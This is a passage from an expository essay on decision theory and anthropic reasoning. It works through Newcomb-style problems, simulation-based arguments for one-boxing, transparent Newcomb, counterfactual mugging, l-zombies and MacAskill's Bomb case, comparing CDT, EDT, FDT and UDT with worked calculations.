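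People might need a probability of being someone in particular to know what to expect. One critic of UDT argued that someone who went through many copying experiments would remember some frequency of results, so there must be a fact about what to anticipate. Dai replied that an outsider could already tell which copies would remember which frequencies, and that a remembered frequency can be a bad guide to action. In Dai's example, each round turns one person into three, labelled A, B and C, who guess whether they are A before they learn their labels. Each then gets a further copy, who eats a cake if the guess was right. At the end of the round, only the original A survives to play again. Everyone who starts a new round therefore remembers always having been A, yet guessing "not A" gives cake to two copies and guessing "A" gives it to only one. The critic thought that killing the other copies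 was cheating, and the two did not settle the question.

Armstrong later gave up the view that anthropic probabilities do not exist. *Anthropic probabilities* holds that there are several, each correctly answering a different question, and that the relevant one depends on the decision problem. Armstrong (2021) illustrates this in *Anthropics* with a machine that creates one person in a tunnel if a coin lands heads and 99 if it lands tails. Across both possible worlds, 1% of the people in tunnels are in a heads world, which is SIA's answer. Half of the worlds with people in tunnels are heads worlds, which is SSA's answer if nobody else exists. Someone who says "the coin landed heads" can ask whether she wants most of her copies to be right or wants them to be right in most worlds.

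This is more satisfying than refusing to answer, but it still doesn't tell a person in the tunnel how surprised to be if she learns that the coin landed heads. *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* suggests that experience could settle this. In a repeated game without memory loss, a UDT agent weighs her copies' welfare by an average of the SSA and SIA weights. Each instance comes to act on whichever rule makes its memories more likely. It seems to have learned which rule is true, but different instances learn different answers, and they do so only because the agent's values gave weight to both rules at the start.

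Carlsmith accepts that people who worry about inconsistency over time can adopt an updateless theory, but advises them not to abandon epistemology. He takes seriously Carl Shulman's complaint that someone who believes SIA but always acts as an updateless theory recommends is like a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. He answers that the conclusion depends on assumptions about altruism, averages and what a choice controls, which many people reject. Those people can still ask whether humanity is likely to end soon. Carlsmith also suspects that any attempt to replace the question will raise a new version of the choice between 1/2 and 1/3. In ADT, that choice reappears when Beauty prices the coupon, because she has to decide whether a second winner makes the outcome better before she knows what to pay.

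## Treating a prediction as a place one might be

Anthropic decision theory doesn't require an agent to ask which copy she is, but another approach to Newcomb's problem does. Someone looking at the two boxes might be the person who will take the money home, or she might be a simulation that the predictor is running to predict what that person will do. If she thinks she may be the simulation, she can follow causal decision theory and still take one box, as a follower of FDT would.

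### A causal reason to take one box

Suppose the predictor runs an accurate simulation of the agent and fills box B if and only if the simulation takes one box. The simulation has the same thoughts as the agent, so she can't tell from her thoughts which of the two she is, and she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, which the real agent will collect. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her the $1,000 in box A. Provided that she cares about the real agent's winnings in both cases, the advantage of one-boxing is

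0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Before the prediction, a policy of one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than a policy of two-boxing. This is twice the $499,500 advantage that each instance calculates, because two instances carry out the policy and each counts only the effects of her own act.

Suppose the agent thinks she is the simulation with probability c. With Newcomb's usual prizes, one-boxing is better whenever c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, so c only has to be above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

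In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson described a predictor who had played the game hundreds of times without ever being wrong, and proposed a solution along these lines. The statistician Radford Neal made a similar argument the following year. According to FQxI's article *Outside the Box*, several researchers reached the idea independently. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits Aaronson, Neal and Jessica Taylor, whose theorem about CDT and SIA covers exact copies.

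Neal's version, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), includes an update rule. He proposes that a person should condition on the fact that somebody has her memories, in every detail, but not on the fact that she is that somebody. A world with more observers in her position is more likely to contain somebody with exactly those memories, so the rule usually agrees with SIA and gives 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. The choice of update rule matters when the predictor only sometimes runs a simulation.

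### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who fills box B with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if she two-boxes. Before the prediction, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

They model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill box B. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills it if and only if the simulation takes one box. The problem now has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails. Under SIA, the agent gives 1/3 to being the real agent after heads, 1/3 to being the real agent after tails, and 1/3 to being the simulation. If she follows CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

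1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

The expected number of instances is 1.5, and 1.5 times this advantage is $499,000, the difference between the two policies.

A halfer assigns a probability of only 1/4 to being the simulation. She also takes one box, since her expected gain from doing so is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250, but she would choose badly for some larger amounts in box A. One-boxing raises the chance that box B is full by 0.5, so the best policy is to leave up to $500,000 in box A. The table shows the most that each kind of agent would leave there.

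| What her choice settles | SIA | Minimal-reference-class SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the act of the instance she is | $500,000 | $333,333 |
| The real act and the simulated act together | $666,667 | $500,000 |

The upper row describes CDT and the lower row FDT. Cooper and colleagues draw the same contrast. An agent who uses the simulation argument influences either her physical choice or the prediction, never both, whereas a follower of FDT influences both. Like the absentminded driver, the follower of FDT therefore shouldn't combine FDT with SIA. If box A held $600,000, that combination would lead her to leave the money and lose $100,000 on average.

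FDT doesn't require the agent to doubt who she is. She would take one box even if she were certain that she was flesh and blood, whereas a follower of CDT with the same certainty would take both.

### A twin who is not an exact copy

The argument is harder to apply when another person resembles the agent but is not a copy of her. Cooper and colleagues give an example with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. The authorities wake Theodora twice to ask for her decision, and a drug makes her forget the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora counts as cooperating, and gains 2 by defecting herself.

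Dorothea can randomize, and her policy is evidence about Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 when p is 0 to 5/6 when p is 1. Dorothea can reproduce it exactly by supposing that at each waking Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

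If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, cooperating raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. This benefits the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(p). The advantage of cooperating is therefore

6/7 × 3 × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

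This is zero at p ≈ 0.88 and p ≈ 0.36, so a follower of CDT who expects to use either probability has no reason to change it. The whole plan is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest at 0.88 (about 2.19) and lowest at 0.36 (about 1.68). Always defecting, worth about 2.08, is stable too, because one simulation cannot change a majority when the others agree. Dorothea can therefore carry out the best plan by reasoning from her beliefs about where she is, but this reasoning doesn't lead her to it from a worse one. An FDT agent who takes Theodora's behaviour to depend on her own output would compare the plans directly and choose 0.88.

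### How much simulations can represent

Cooper and colleagues generalize the example. They call any part of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy a *dependant*, and use a dependence function like F to describe how it varies. If the function is the identity, the dependant is effectively an exact copy of the agent.

An agent can model a dependant as running a fixed number of simulations and responding to what they do if and only if the dependence function is a polynomial that she can write without negative coefficients. The polynomial may use the probabilities of all her acts, so Dorothea's F qualifies despite the minus sign:

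F(p) = (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³.

The function 4p(1 − p) does not qualify. A dependant that followed this function would never cooperate if the agent always defected, so it would have to defect whenever all N simulations defected. But when p is 1/2, the dependant would have to cooperate with certainty, even though all N simulations would defect with probability 1/2ᴺ.

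If a simulation model exists, the result for exact copies also holds for imperfect ones. Every ex ante optimal policy is then stable for an agent who follows CDT and updates by SIA within the model.

If the dependence function is only continuous, the agent can approximate it by imagining a dependant that samples her policy many times and applies the function to the observed frequencies. As the number of samples grows, the approximation becomes as close as she likes, and some sequence of stable policies in the approximate problems converges to the set of ex ante optimal ones. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because someone could make almost any policy the limit of stable ones by adding tiny ripples to the approximations.

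A differentiable function allows a more direct method, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT). ("Generalised Thirding" is their name for SIA's probabilities.) The agent needs no simulations. For each dependant she picks a weight ρ and a pair of probabilities, τ(C) and τ(D), that the dependant will cooperate if she cooperates or defects in its place. With two acts, these must satisfy

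F(p) = p × τ(C) + (1 − p) × τ(D)

F′(p) = ρ × [τ(C) − τ(D)],

where F′(p) is the slope of F. Her probability of being in a dependant's place is proportional to ρ times the number of occasions on which she expects it to act. A larger ρ makes her think she is more likely to be there, but it makes her act matter less if she is. The two effects cancel, so only the slope of F affects her ranking of the acts. For this reason, GGT has the same stable policies as the simulation models whenever both apply, and they again include every ex ante optimal policy.

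Cooper and colleagues demonstrate GGT on a variant in which a drug may confuse Dorothea, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial in p. With weights of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, Dorothea assigns probability 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6 to being herself. The advantage of cooperating is then 5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, and always cooperating is both the best plan and the only stable one.

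But other weights are permissible. If Dorothea is certain she will cooperate, she can give both twins a weight of 1, which raises her probability of being herself to 1/3 and still leads her to cooperate. The weights can also vary in the case of the 75% predictor. Instead of tossing a coin, the predictor might always simulate the agent and then follow the simulation with probability 0.75. The agent would then assign probability 1/2, instead of 1/3, to being the simulation, and her advantage from one-boxing would be $249,500. Multiplied by two instances, this is again $499,000.

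The accuracy of a prediction does not determine how likely one is to be inside it. An agent who knows how the predictor works can use that knowledge to choose a model, but otherwise many sets of beliefs support the same acts. This invites DiGiovanni's complaint about choosing beliefs to fit the verdicts one wants. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. Their one restriction is that the beliefs may not depend on the payoffs, so an agent can't adjust them until she likes the answer.

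### Problems that no such belief can solve

Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach fails for some discontinuous dependence functions. In one example, a demon gives an agent a bottle of wine. He poisoned it the day before if and only if he predicted that she would drink it with a probability above zero. Good wine is worth 1 to her, no wine 0 and poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink, because the wine is poisoned under any other policy.

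Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is in the demon's place, her choice doesn't matter, because nobody will drink the wine. If she is the person with the bottle, the wine is safe and drinking gains her 1. As long as she gives any probability to being that person, she prefers to drink, so the best policy is not stable.

The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. The first is that an agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself who may exist, and thinks that choosing an act as that copy makes the copy more likely to do it. The second is that she gives no probability to situations that cannot arise under her policy. Both conditions are hard to reject. A follower of FDT who treats the poisoning as dependent on her output avoids this difficulty, because she compares never drinking, worth 0, with drinking with probability p,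 worth −100p.

The sudden jump at zero causes the trouble. If the demon instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, he would usually leave the wine unpoisoned for an agent with a small chance of drinking. The best policy would then be to drink with probability 1/202, and that policy would be stable for a follower of CDT who assigned probability 1/2 to being the simulation.

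The results also require instances to randomize independently. In another example, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains $0.50 on average. If their coins must always agree, taking a box always loses $1, so she should take neither. But an agent who expects the simulation to take neither box, and who thinks she might be real, expects to gain $0.50 by taking one. Again, no reasonable belief about where she is makes the best policy stable.

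### Predictions from statistics and from simulations

Cooper and colleagues leave open what produces the link between a policy and a prediction. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice depends on what produces that link.

A predictor can do better than chance without simulating anyone. She could sort people into categories using ordinary facts about their lives, and predict that each person will do what most people in the same category have done. EDT and CDT disagree once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and Neal thinks this method could almost certainly achieve that. It is harder to ensure that participants have no private reason to think they are more or less predictable than others. Neal criticizes a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such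 students take both boxes, so she can work out that box B is empty and no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

Neal thinks people should take both boxes when the prediction comes from statistics, and argues for this with an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor fills everyone's box B if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose you are a typical adult in Toronto, and you know that 80% of adults there would make the same choice, but not which one. Whatever you choose, you should be 80% confident that the majority would choose it too, so EDT seems to favour one-boxing. But box B has the same contents for everyone, and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, so one-boxers can't point to their greater wealth as they can in the usual problem.

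With individual predictions, countless facts about someone's upbringing, reading or genes may connect her choice with those of the people in the predictor's records. Neal argues that if she knew the connection, she should take both boxes, whatever it was, so she should also take both when she doesn't know it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this kind of inference because learning the connection changes the problem: her act is then no longer evidence of what the box contains. Neal's impersonal case challenges this reply, but it cannot refute someone who thinks evidence is what matters.

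Neal believes that an accuracy such as 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts and surroundings, since her choice might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. Nobody can build such a simulation today, and quantum physics rules out a perfect one, but it is unknown whether a good enough one is possible. If it is, and if the simulation is conscious, Neal recommends taking one box. Under CDT, the advantage of doing so is $499,500, however well the choices of the participant and her simulation match. Under EDT, it is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, because EDT also takes into account what her choice suggests about the other instance.

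Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. Intuitions for one-boxing are strongest when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only simulations can be that accurate, those intuitions no longer count against CDT. The argument is weaker against FDT, because someone who follows FDT can also distinguish a predictor who reproduces their reasoning from one who consults records about other people.

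If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations and follows the majority, Neal finds that it may be best to randomize. With three simulations, the best policy is to take one box with probability of about 0.99983. This brings in $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than always one-boxing, because a single stray simulation cannot change the majority while the real participant occasionally collects the extra $1,000. A participant gives 1/4 to being real and 3/4 to being a simulation, so for her the advantage of one-boxing is

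3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This advantage is zero at the best policy. It falls below zero if she raises p slightly and rises above zero if she lowers p slightly, so the policy is stable. But at p = 0 the advantage is −$250, so a participant who expects all her instances to take both boxes will do the same, although that policy is worth only $1,000. Thinking she is probably a simulation doesn't help her, because she also expects the other two simulations to outvote her. A follower of FDT who sets the probability for every instance together chooses p = 0.99983 instead.

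### Predictors that do not simulate

The first commenter on Aaronson's post objected that someone might predict behaviour without emulating a whole person. Neal's answer is to take both boxes in such cases. Cooper and colleagues consider the possibility that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If a prediction is sure to match her act, she might then treat it as an exact copy of herself, even if nobody ran a simulation.

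This idea has strange results when applied widely. Suppose a predictor who uses only statistics is right 80% of the time. With GGT, the agent can assign probability 1/2 to being the prediction, in which case one-boxing would raise the chance of a full box from 0.2 to 0.8. One-boxing then seems better by 0.5 × 0.6 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $299,500. Neal's follower of CDT would take both boxes in the same situation, even though the two agents use the same causal theory and disagree only about what they might be.

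The formal definition of a dependant does not exclude the smoking lesion either. An agent who regarded her policy as evidence about the lesion could give some probability to being the lesion, and would then abstain from smoking as if her choice could remove it. Cooper and colleagues' method must reproduce EDT's verdict here because their standard for judging policies, like EDT, conditions on the agent's policy. An agent following FDT would still smoke. For CDT to agree with the best plan, an agent may also have to think she might be someone whose observations differ from her own, such as a twin with shoes of another colour.

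Participants may also be unsure how the predictor works, a case that Neal sets aside. Suppose a participant assigns probability m to the predictor having run a conscious simulation of her, and keeps that probability under the minimal rule. Her probability of being the simulation is then m/2, so with the usual prizes she should take one box if m is above about 0.2%. Neal's advice to take both boxes therefore requires her to be at least 99.8% sure that the predictor used only statistics. That confidence is reasonable with present technology, but it would be much less reasonable after a long record of perfect predictions.

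### Selfish and unconscious simulations

A simulation never receives any money, and the predictor will probably switch it off soon after it chooses. If it cares only about itself, it has no reason to prefer either option. An agent who cares only about herself should therefore act as if she were real, and Neal accepts that she would then take both boxes under CDT and one under EDT. Under FDT she would also take one, because the real agent's own winnings depend on the output of the function she shares with the simulation.

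Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. Who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about a person almost identical to her seems to have no reason to care about her future self. But she may care about her future self because that self will remember being her, whereas the real agent will never remember what the simulation thought. A better defence of one-boxing is that it requires very little concern for the real agent. If an agent assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation, she only has to value a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. If box A held $600,000, though, she would have to value that dollar at more than 60 cents, and the objection that she might be selfish would be serious.

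The argument also requires that a simulation could have the agent's experiences. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if it is organized in the right way, whatever it is made of. Someone who thinks a simulation would behave like a person but experience nothing can infer from her own experience that she is not a simulation. Neal would have her treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes, although an unconscious simulation might match her choice as reliably as a conscious one.

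Functionalism does not always settle how many minds there are. If the participant were an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer, a predictor could duplicate it perfectly. Neal notes that it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one, and doesn't assume that the right choice for the AI would be the same as for a human.

With the usual prizes, a follower of CDT who is unsure whether simulations are conscious will take one box unless she thinks it extremely unlikely that they are. The uncertainty matters more when box A holds $600,000. Suppose she is sure that the predictor has run an accurate simulation, and assigns probability 1/2 to its being conscious before she takes her own experience into account. Under SIA, her probability of being the simulation is 1/3. Taking one box then seems worth about $66,667 less than taking both (1/3 × $1,000,000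 − 2/3 × $600,000), so she takes both and leaves with $600,000. A follower of FDT takes one box and leaves with $1,000,000, because the simulation gives the same output as she does whether or not it is conscious.

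## Observations that may occur only inside a prediction

In the original Newcomb's problem, the real agent and her simulation both see $1,000 in box A and a closed box B, whatever they would choose. In Transparent Newcomb, the simulation's choice determines what the real agent sees, so the simulation may see a full box B that the real agent never sees. What an agent can infer from seeing a full box therefore depends on what she would choose when she sees it.

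### Who sees the full box

Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. She simulates the agent facing two full boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the real box B if and only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 in box A. If the agent always takes both boxes, so does the simulation, so the real agent finds box B empty and only the simulation sees a full box B. If the agent always takes only box B, the simulation and the real agent both see it full.

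Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box on seeing box B full. The simulation always sees a full box and the real agent sees one with probability p, so under SIA an agent who sees a full box is real with probability p/(1 + p). This is 1/2 if she always takes one box, 1/3 if she tosses a fair coin and 0 if she always takes both. The minimal rule gives p/2, which agrees with SIA at p = 0 and p = 1. The predictor described by Yudkowsky and Soares is right only 99% of the time. If the predictor runs the simulation but acts against its choice 1% of the time, an agent who always takes both boxes and sees a full one is real with probability 1/101.

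Return to the perfect predictor, and suppose the agent follows CDT, updates by SIA, cares about the real agent's winnings and expects to take one box. She is equally likely to be simulated or real. If she is the simulation, switching to both boxes leaves box B empty, and the real agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she is real, switching gains her $1,000. Keeping to one box is better by

0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000,

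so one-boxing is stable. Two-boxing is not. An agent who expects to take both boxes knows, on seeing a full one, that she must be the simulation, and that taking one box would put $1,000,000 in front of the real agent. For any p, the advantage of one-boxing is ($1,000,000 − $2,000p)/(1 + p), which is always positive. No bad policy is stable here.

EDT's recommendation also changes. Its followers usually take both boxes because they condition on box B being full. A follower who conditions only on seeing a full box leaves open whether the box is real. She could then infer from taking both that she is the simulation and that the real agent will get $1,000, so she takes only box B. She also has no reason to wear the blindfold that Yudkowsky and Soares say a follower of EDT would otherwise pay to wear.

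Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. This is true of real people who see a full box, but if the predictor is perfect, no real person who would take both boxes ever sees a full box.

An agent can go wrong by letting her policy affect her beliefs in this way. In a case by Fallenstein, Omega wakes someone in the year 2100 and may hand her a button that will harm her greatly if she presses it. She gets the button if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. Suppose the two fates were equally likely and Omega is right 99% of the time. Then she has a 50% chance of getting the button whatever her policy. Given that she has it, the probability that humanity flourished is 99% if she presses it and 1% if she doesn't. A follower of EDT who conditions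 on having the button and cares enough about humanity will press it. A follower of FDT won't, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on her output.

### Paying for a prize one cannot win

In Transparent Newcomb, agents who leave the $1,000 usually do find a full box. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*, offers no such compensation. In Nesov's version, an honest Omega asks for $100 after tails, and would have paid $10,000 after heads if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. (Dai's version swaps heads and tails.)

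An agent who conditions on tails refuses, since paying can now only cost her $100. This is the answer under both CDT and EDT, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Nesov specifies that she will never meet Omega again, so paying now can't bring her money later. He also has the reader assume that the coin lands tails in almost every branch of the universe, so she can't be paying to make her counterparts in other branches richer.

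Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. If the agent had known about the game then, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. But she hears of it only after the coin has landed. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers a more general commitment, to always act as one would have wanted to commit to acting. As DiGiovanni also argued, such a commitment binds only those who have made it, so anyone else will pay for the sake of the $4,950 only if she already thinks she should choose using the earlier probabilities.

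The $4,950 figure also holds only if she was going to play this game and not another. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If she meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent can ignore No-mega only if it conditions on having met Omega. Other commenters replied that she is just as likely to meet a predictor that rewards payers, so the two cancel out. That seems reasonable, but it depends on her prior, which Nesov's description doesn't specify.

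### The chance of being Omega's simulation

Hearing that the coin landed tails is weaker evidence if Omega predicts by simulation. Suppose Omega simulates the agent only after heads, to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. It must tell the simulation that the coin landed tails. One agent therefore hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, the simulation after heads and the real agent after tails. Under both SIA and the minimal rule, hearing "tails" leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. For a follower of CDT who cares about the real agent's money, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss.

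If Omega runs its simulation before tossing the coin, one agent hears "tails" if the coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails, so the update rule matters. The best advance plan is to pay any price up to $10,000 for the chance of the prize. The table shows the most each kind of agent would pay.

| What her choice settles | SIA | Minimal-reference-class SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the act of the instance she is | $10,000 | $20,000 |
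| The acts of all instances that hear "tails" | $5,000 | $10,000 |

At Nesov's price of $100, all four pay. A CDT follower pays if her probability of being the simulation whose answer decides the prize is more than 1/100 of her probability of being real.

This justification also works for people who have never committed to anything. *Disentangling four motivations* calls it simple and elegant but lists several difficulties. The justification conflicts slightly with the assumption that Omega is honest, because Omega tells the simulation something false about the coin. Simulating a very large mind takes a lot of computation, and a coarser simulation might choose differently. Omega could also simulate an agent with the same algorithm but different goals, which is mainly a problem for CDT. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulation wants staplers, Omega can still learn what the algorithm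 does, but neither agent has a reason to help the other.

### Caring about the other result

An agent may be sure that she is real and that the coin landed tails, and still pay because she cares about what would have happened on heads. With a $100 payment and a $10,000 prize, she pays if a dollar in the heads world matters to her more than a cent in her own. Dai considers an agent who gives such worlds some weight, but less than her own. If the prize were $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, but this agent might refuse.

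Caring about the world where the coin landed the other way looks more sensible in a symmetric version of the game. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Someone who cares equally about both worlds pays and always finishes $9,900 ahead. Someone who conditions on the result, and thinks her answer to heads doesn't affect her answer to tails, always refuses and gets nothing. In Nesov's version, an agent who would pay is richer only if the coin lands heads. The symmetric game is therefore an argument for being the sort of agent who cares about both results, but it doesn't prove that she should pay after tails in Nesov's version.

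Like the simulation argument, this one applies to agents who never made a commitment. But it gives a follower of CDT no reason to pay, because paying has no causal effect on what Omega does after heads. It also works badly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, there is no possible world in which it is odd, and *Disentangling four motivations* calls it nonsensical to care about what happens in an impossible world.

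### People whom nobody runs

If Omega can predict the agent without simulating her, nobody hears "tails" when the coin lands heads. Fallenstein calls the agent who would have heard it an l-zombie, short for "logical zombie". An l-zombie is a program that would compute a human's thoughts if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does. If run, it would produce the words "I think, therefore I am", just as a real person does.

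Fallenstein asks whether people may infer from their experiences that they exist, given that l-zombies' programs contain the same inference. If we refused to make it, we would each have to draw the absurd conclusion that we are almost certainly l-zombies, because in a universe of modest size nobody ever runs most of the possible programs for human minds. The inference is also usually harmless, since everyone who actually makes it is right and what an l-zombie would decide normally affects nothing.

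Counterfactual mugging is an exception, because Omega's act after heads depends on what the program would do on hearing "tails". If the program would reason "I exist, so the coin landed tails, so I should refuse", the real agent loses $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads. Fallenstein concludes that the agent should believe that she exists and that the coin landed tails, but choose as if she had not updated on either. In a version where the survival of humanity is at stake, the agent should make the choice that was best according to the prior and "be deeply sad about it", because she has good reason to think that she is in the world where that choice does harm.

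This reasoning changed Fallenstein's mind about a harder case. Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago, and that it would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a reason to commit to paying, and the argument from commitment doesn't apply. In 2010 Fallenstein thought that people should therefore refuse to pay. Fallenstein later argued that if the sky had been green, we would have been l-zombies, and Omega would still have acted on what we would have chosen.

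Some of Fallenstein's readers doubted that anybody could work out what such a program would do without in effect running it. The researcher Scott Garrabrant answered that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it. A critic replied that a calculator nobody switches on never shows anyone a sum. Both can be right, because FDT needs only the output, while an agent can find herself inside a prediction only if the prediction contains experiences. If she is conscious, she can therefore rule out being an l-zombie. Fallenstein's argument gives her a reason to pay only if she already accepts that one program should be judged by its results in both worlds.

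### Updatelessness as a matter of values

Christiano doubts that an agent whose choice has effects can fail to exist. He asks in what sense copy A does not exist if copy B gets money because of copy A's decision. He suspects that cases like counterfactual mugging seem strange because people misuse the word "exist".

Christiano suggests that being updateless is a matter of values or identity, though he is less sure of this than of his argument about double counting. Suppose someone splits into copies A and B, who live in separate worlds and each have a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing. Before either copy knows her letter, pressing has an expected value to her of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she presses even if she is selfish. Once A sees her letter, her choice depends only on whether she cares about B. For Christiano, an updateless agent cares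 about all her copies, including those who saw something different, while a selfish agent cares only about those who saw the same as she did. Any two agents could gain by agreeing to value each other's welfare, and two copies who don't yet know their letters are especially well placed to do so.

This account fits the two buttons better than it fits counterfactual mugging. B is a real person who gets $2, so anyone who wants people in general to be better off will press. In the mugging, if Omega runs no simulation and the agent gives all her money to charity, paying after tails costs the charity $100 and benefits nobody. Impartial concern for everyone who exists will not make her pay unless she also cares about a world that she believes is not actual. Christiano's question about copy A is a good one if Omega runs a simulation, because someone is then thinking these thoughts after heads. It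 has less force if there is only an l-zombie.

Another writer went further and attributed the whole disagreement between FDT and CDT, in cases where one copy makes a sacrifice for others, to a difference in preferences. On this view, FDT values all copies equally, CDT values only the copy one finds oneself to be, and the dispute over which is rational is mostly verbal. Dai thought this was a fair point and that it helps explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but disagreed that the dispute is mostly verbal. A follower of UDT may value some copies more than others, as long as the weights never change with what she observes. Human values do seem to change with what people observe. Dai finds "just use CDT" unsatisfactory advice for humans because, as Dai told DiGiovanni, people who could modify themselves would abandon CDT.

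A critic objected that in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the follower of FDT doesn't care about her twin and cooperates only because their choices depend on the same function. The objection shows that FDT and CDT differ about more than whom to care for, though the original claim was not about that case. Schwarz's proposal for designing successful agents supports the same conclusion. He would keep CDT and change the agents' values. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and someone too proud to pay a blackmailer will seldom be blackmailed. But Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both transparent boxes. She would also refuse to pay Omega if she were sure that she was real, however much she cared about others, because under CDT her payment can't help anyone.

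### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the sharpest objection to choosing in this way. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the prediction was "right". The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor also left a note saying that the prediction was "right" and that the bomb is in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

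According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take the left box. Suppose she values avoiding the fire at $1,000,000. Judged by the prior, a policy of taking the left box even when she sees a bomb has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴, which is practically nothing, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100. Taking the right box is the better policy only if she values avoiding the fire at more than $100 trillion trillion.

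MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act with the highest utility. CDT and EDT satisfy it in Bomb by recommending the right-hand box. An agent who violates the principle in Transparent Newcomb forgoes $1,000 but still gets $1,000,000, whereas in Bomb she dies. MacAskill therefore considers FDT's verdict in Bomb much worse than even the most implausible verdicts of CDT or EDT.

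Dai replied that the case is ambiguous, because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take the left box, since this costs nothing. In that case, a real agent sees a bomb only when the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. Her response to a bomb played no part in the prediction, so UDT, like CDT, recommends the right box. The note makes this reading natural, since the predictor could not know what to write until the simulation had finished. FDT recommends the left box only if the simulation sees the same bomb and note as the real agent.

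If an agent who sees the bomb may be the predictor's simulation, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she isn't certain what taking the left box would do. If she is the kind of agent who takes the left box, a real instance of her sees a bomb only when the predictor errs. So she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking the left box will spare the real agent both the bomb and the $100 charge for the right box.

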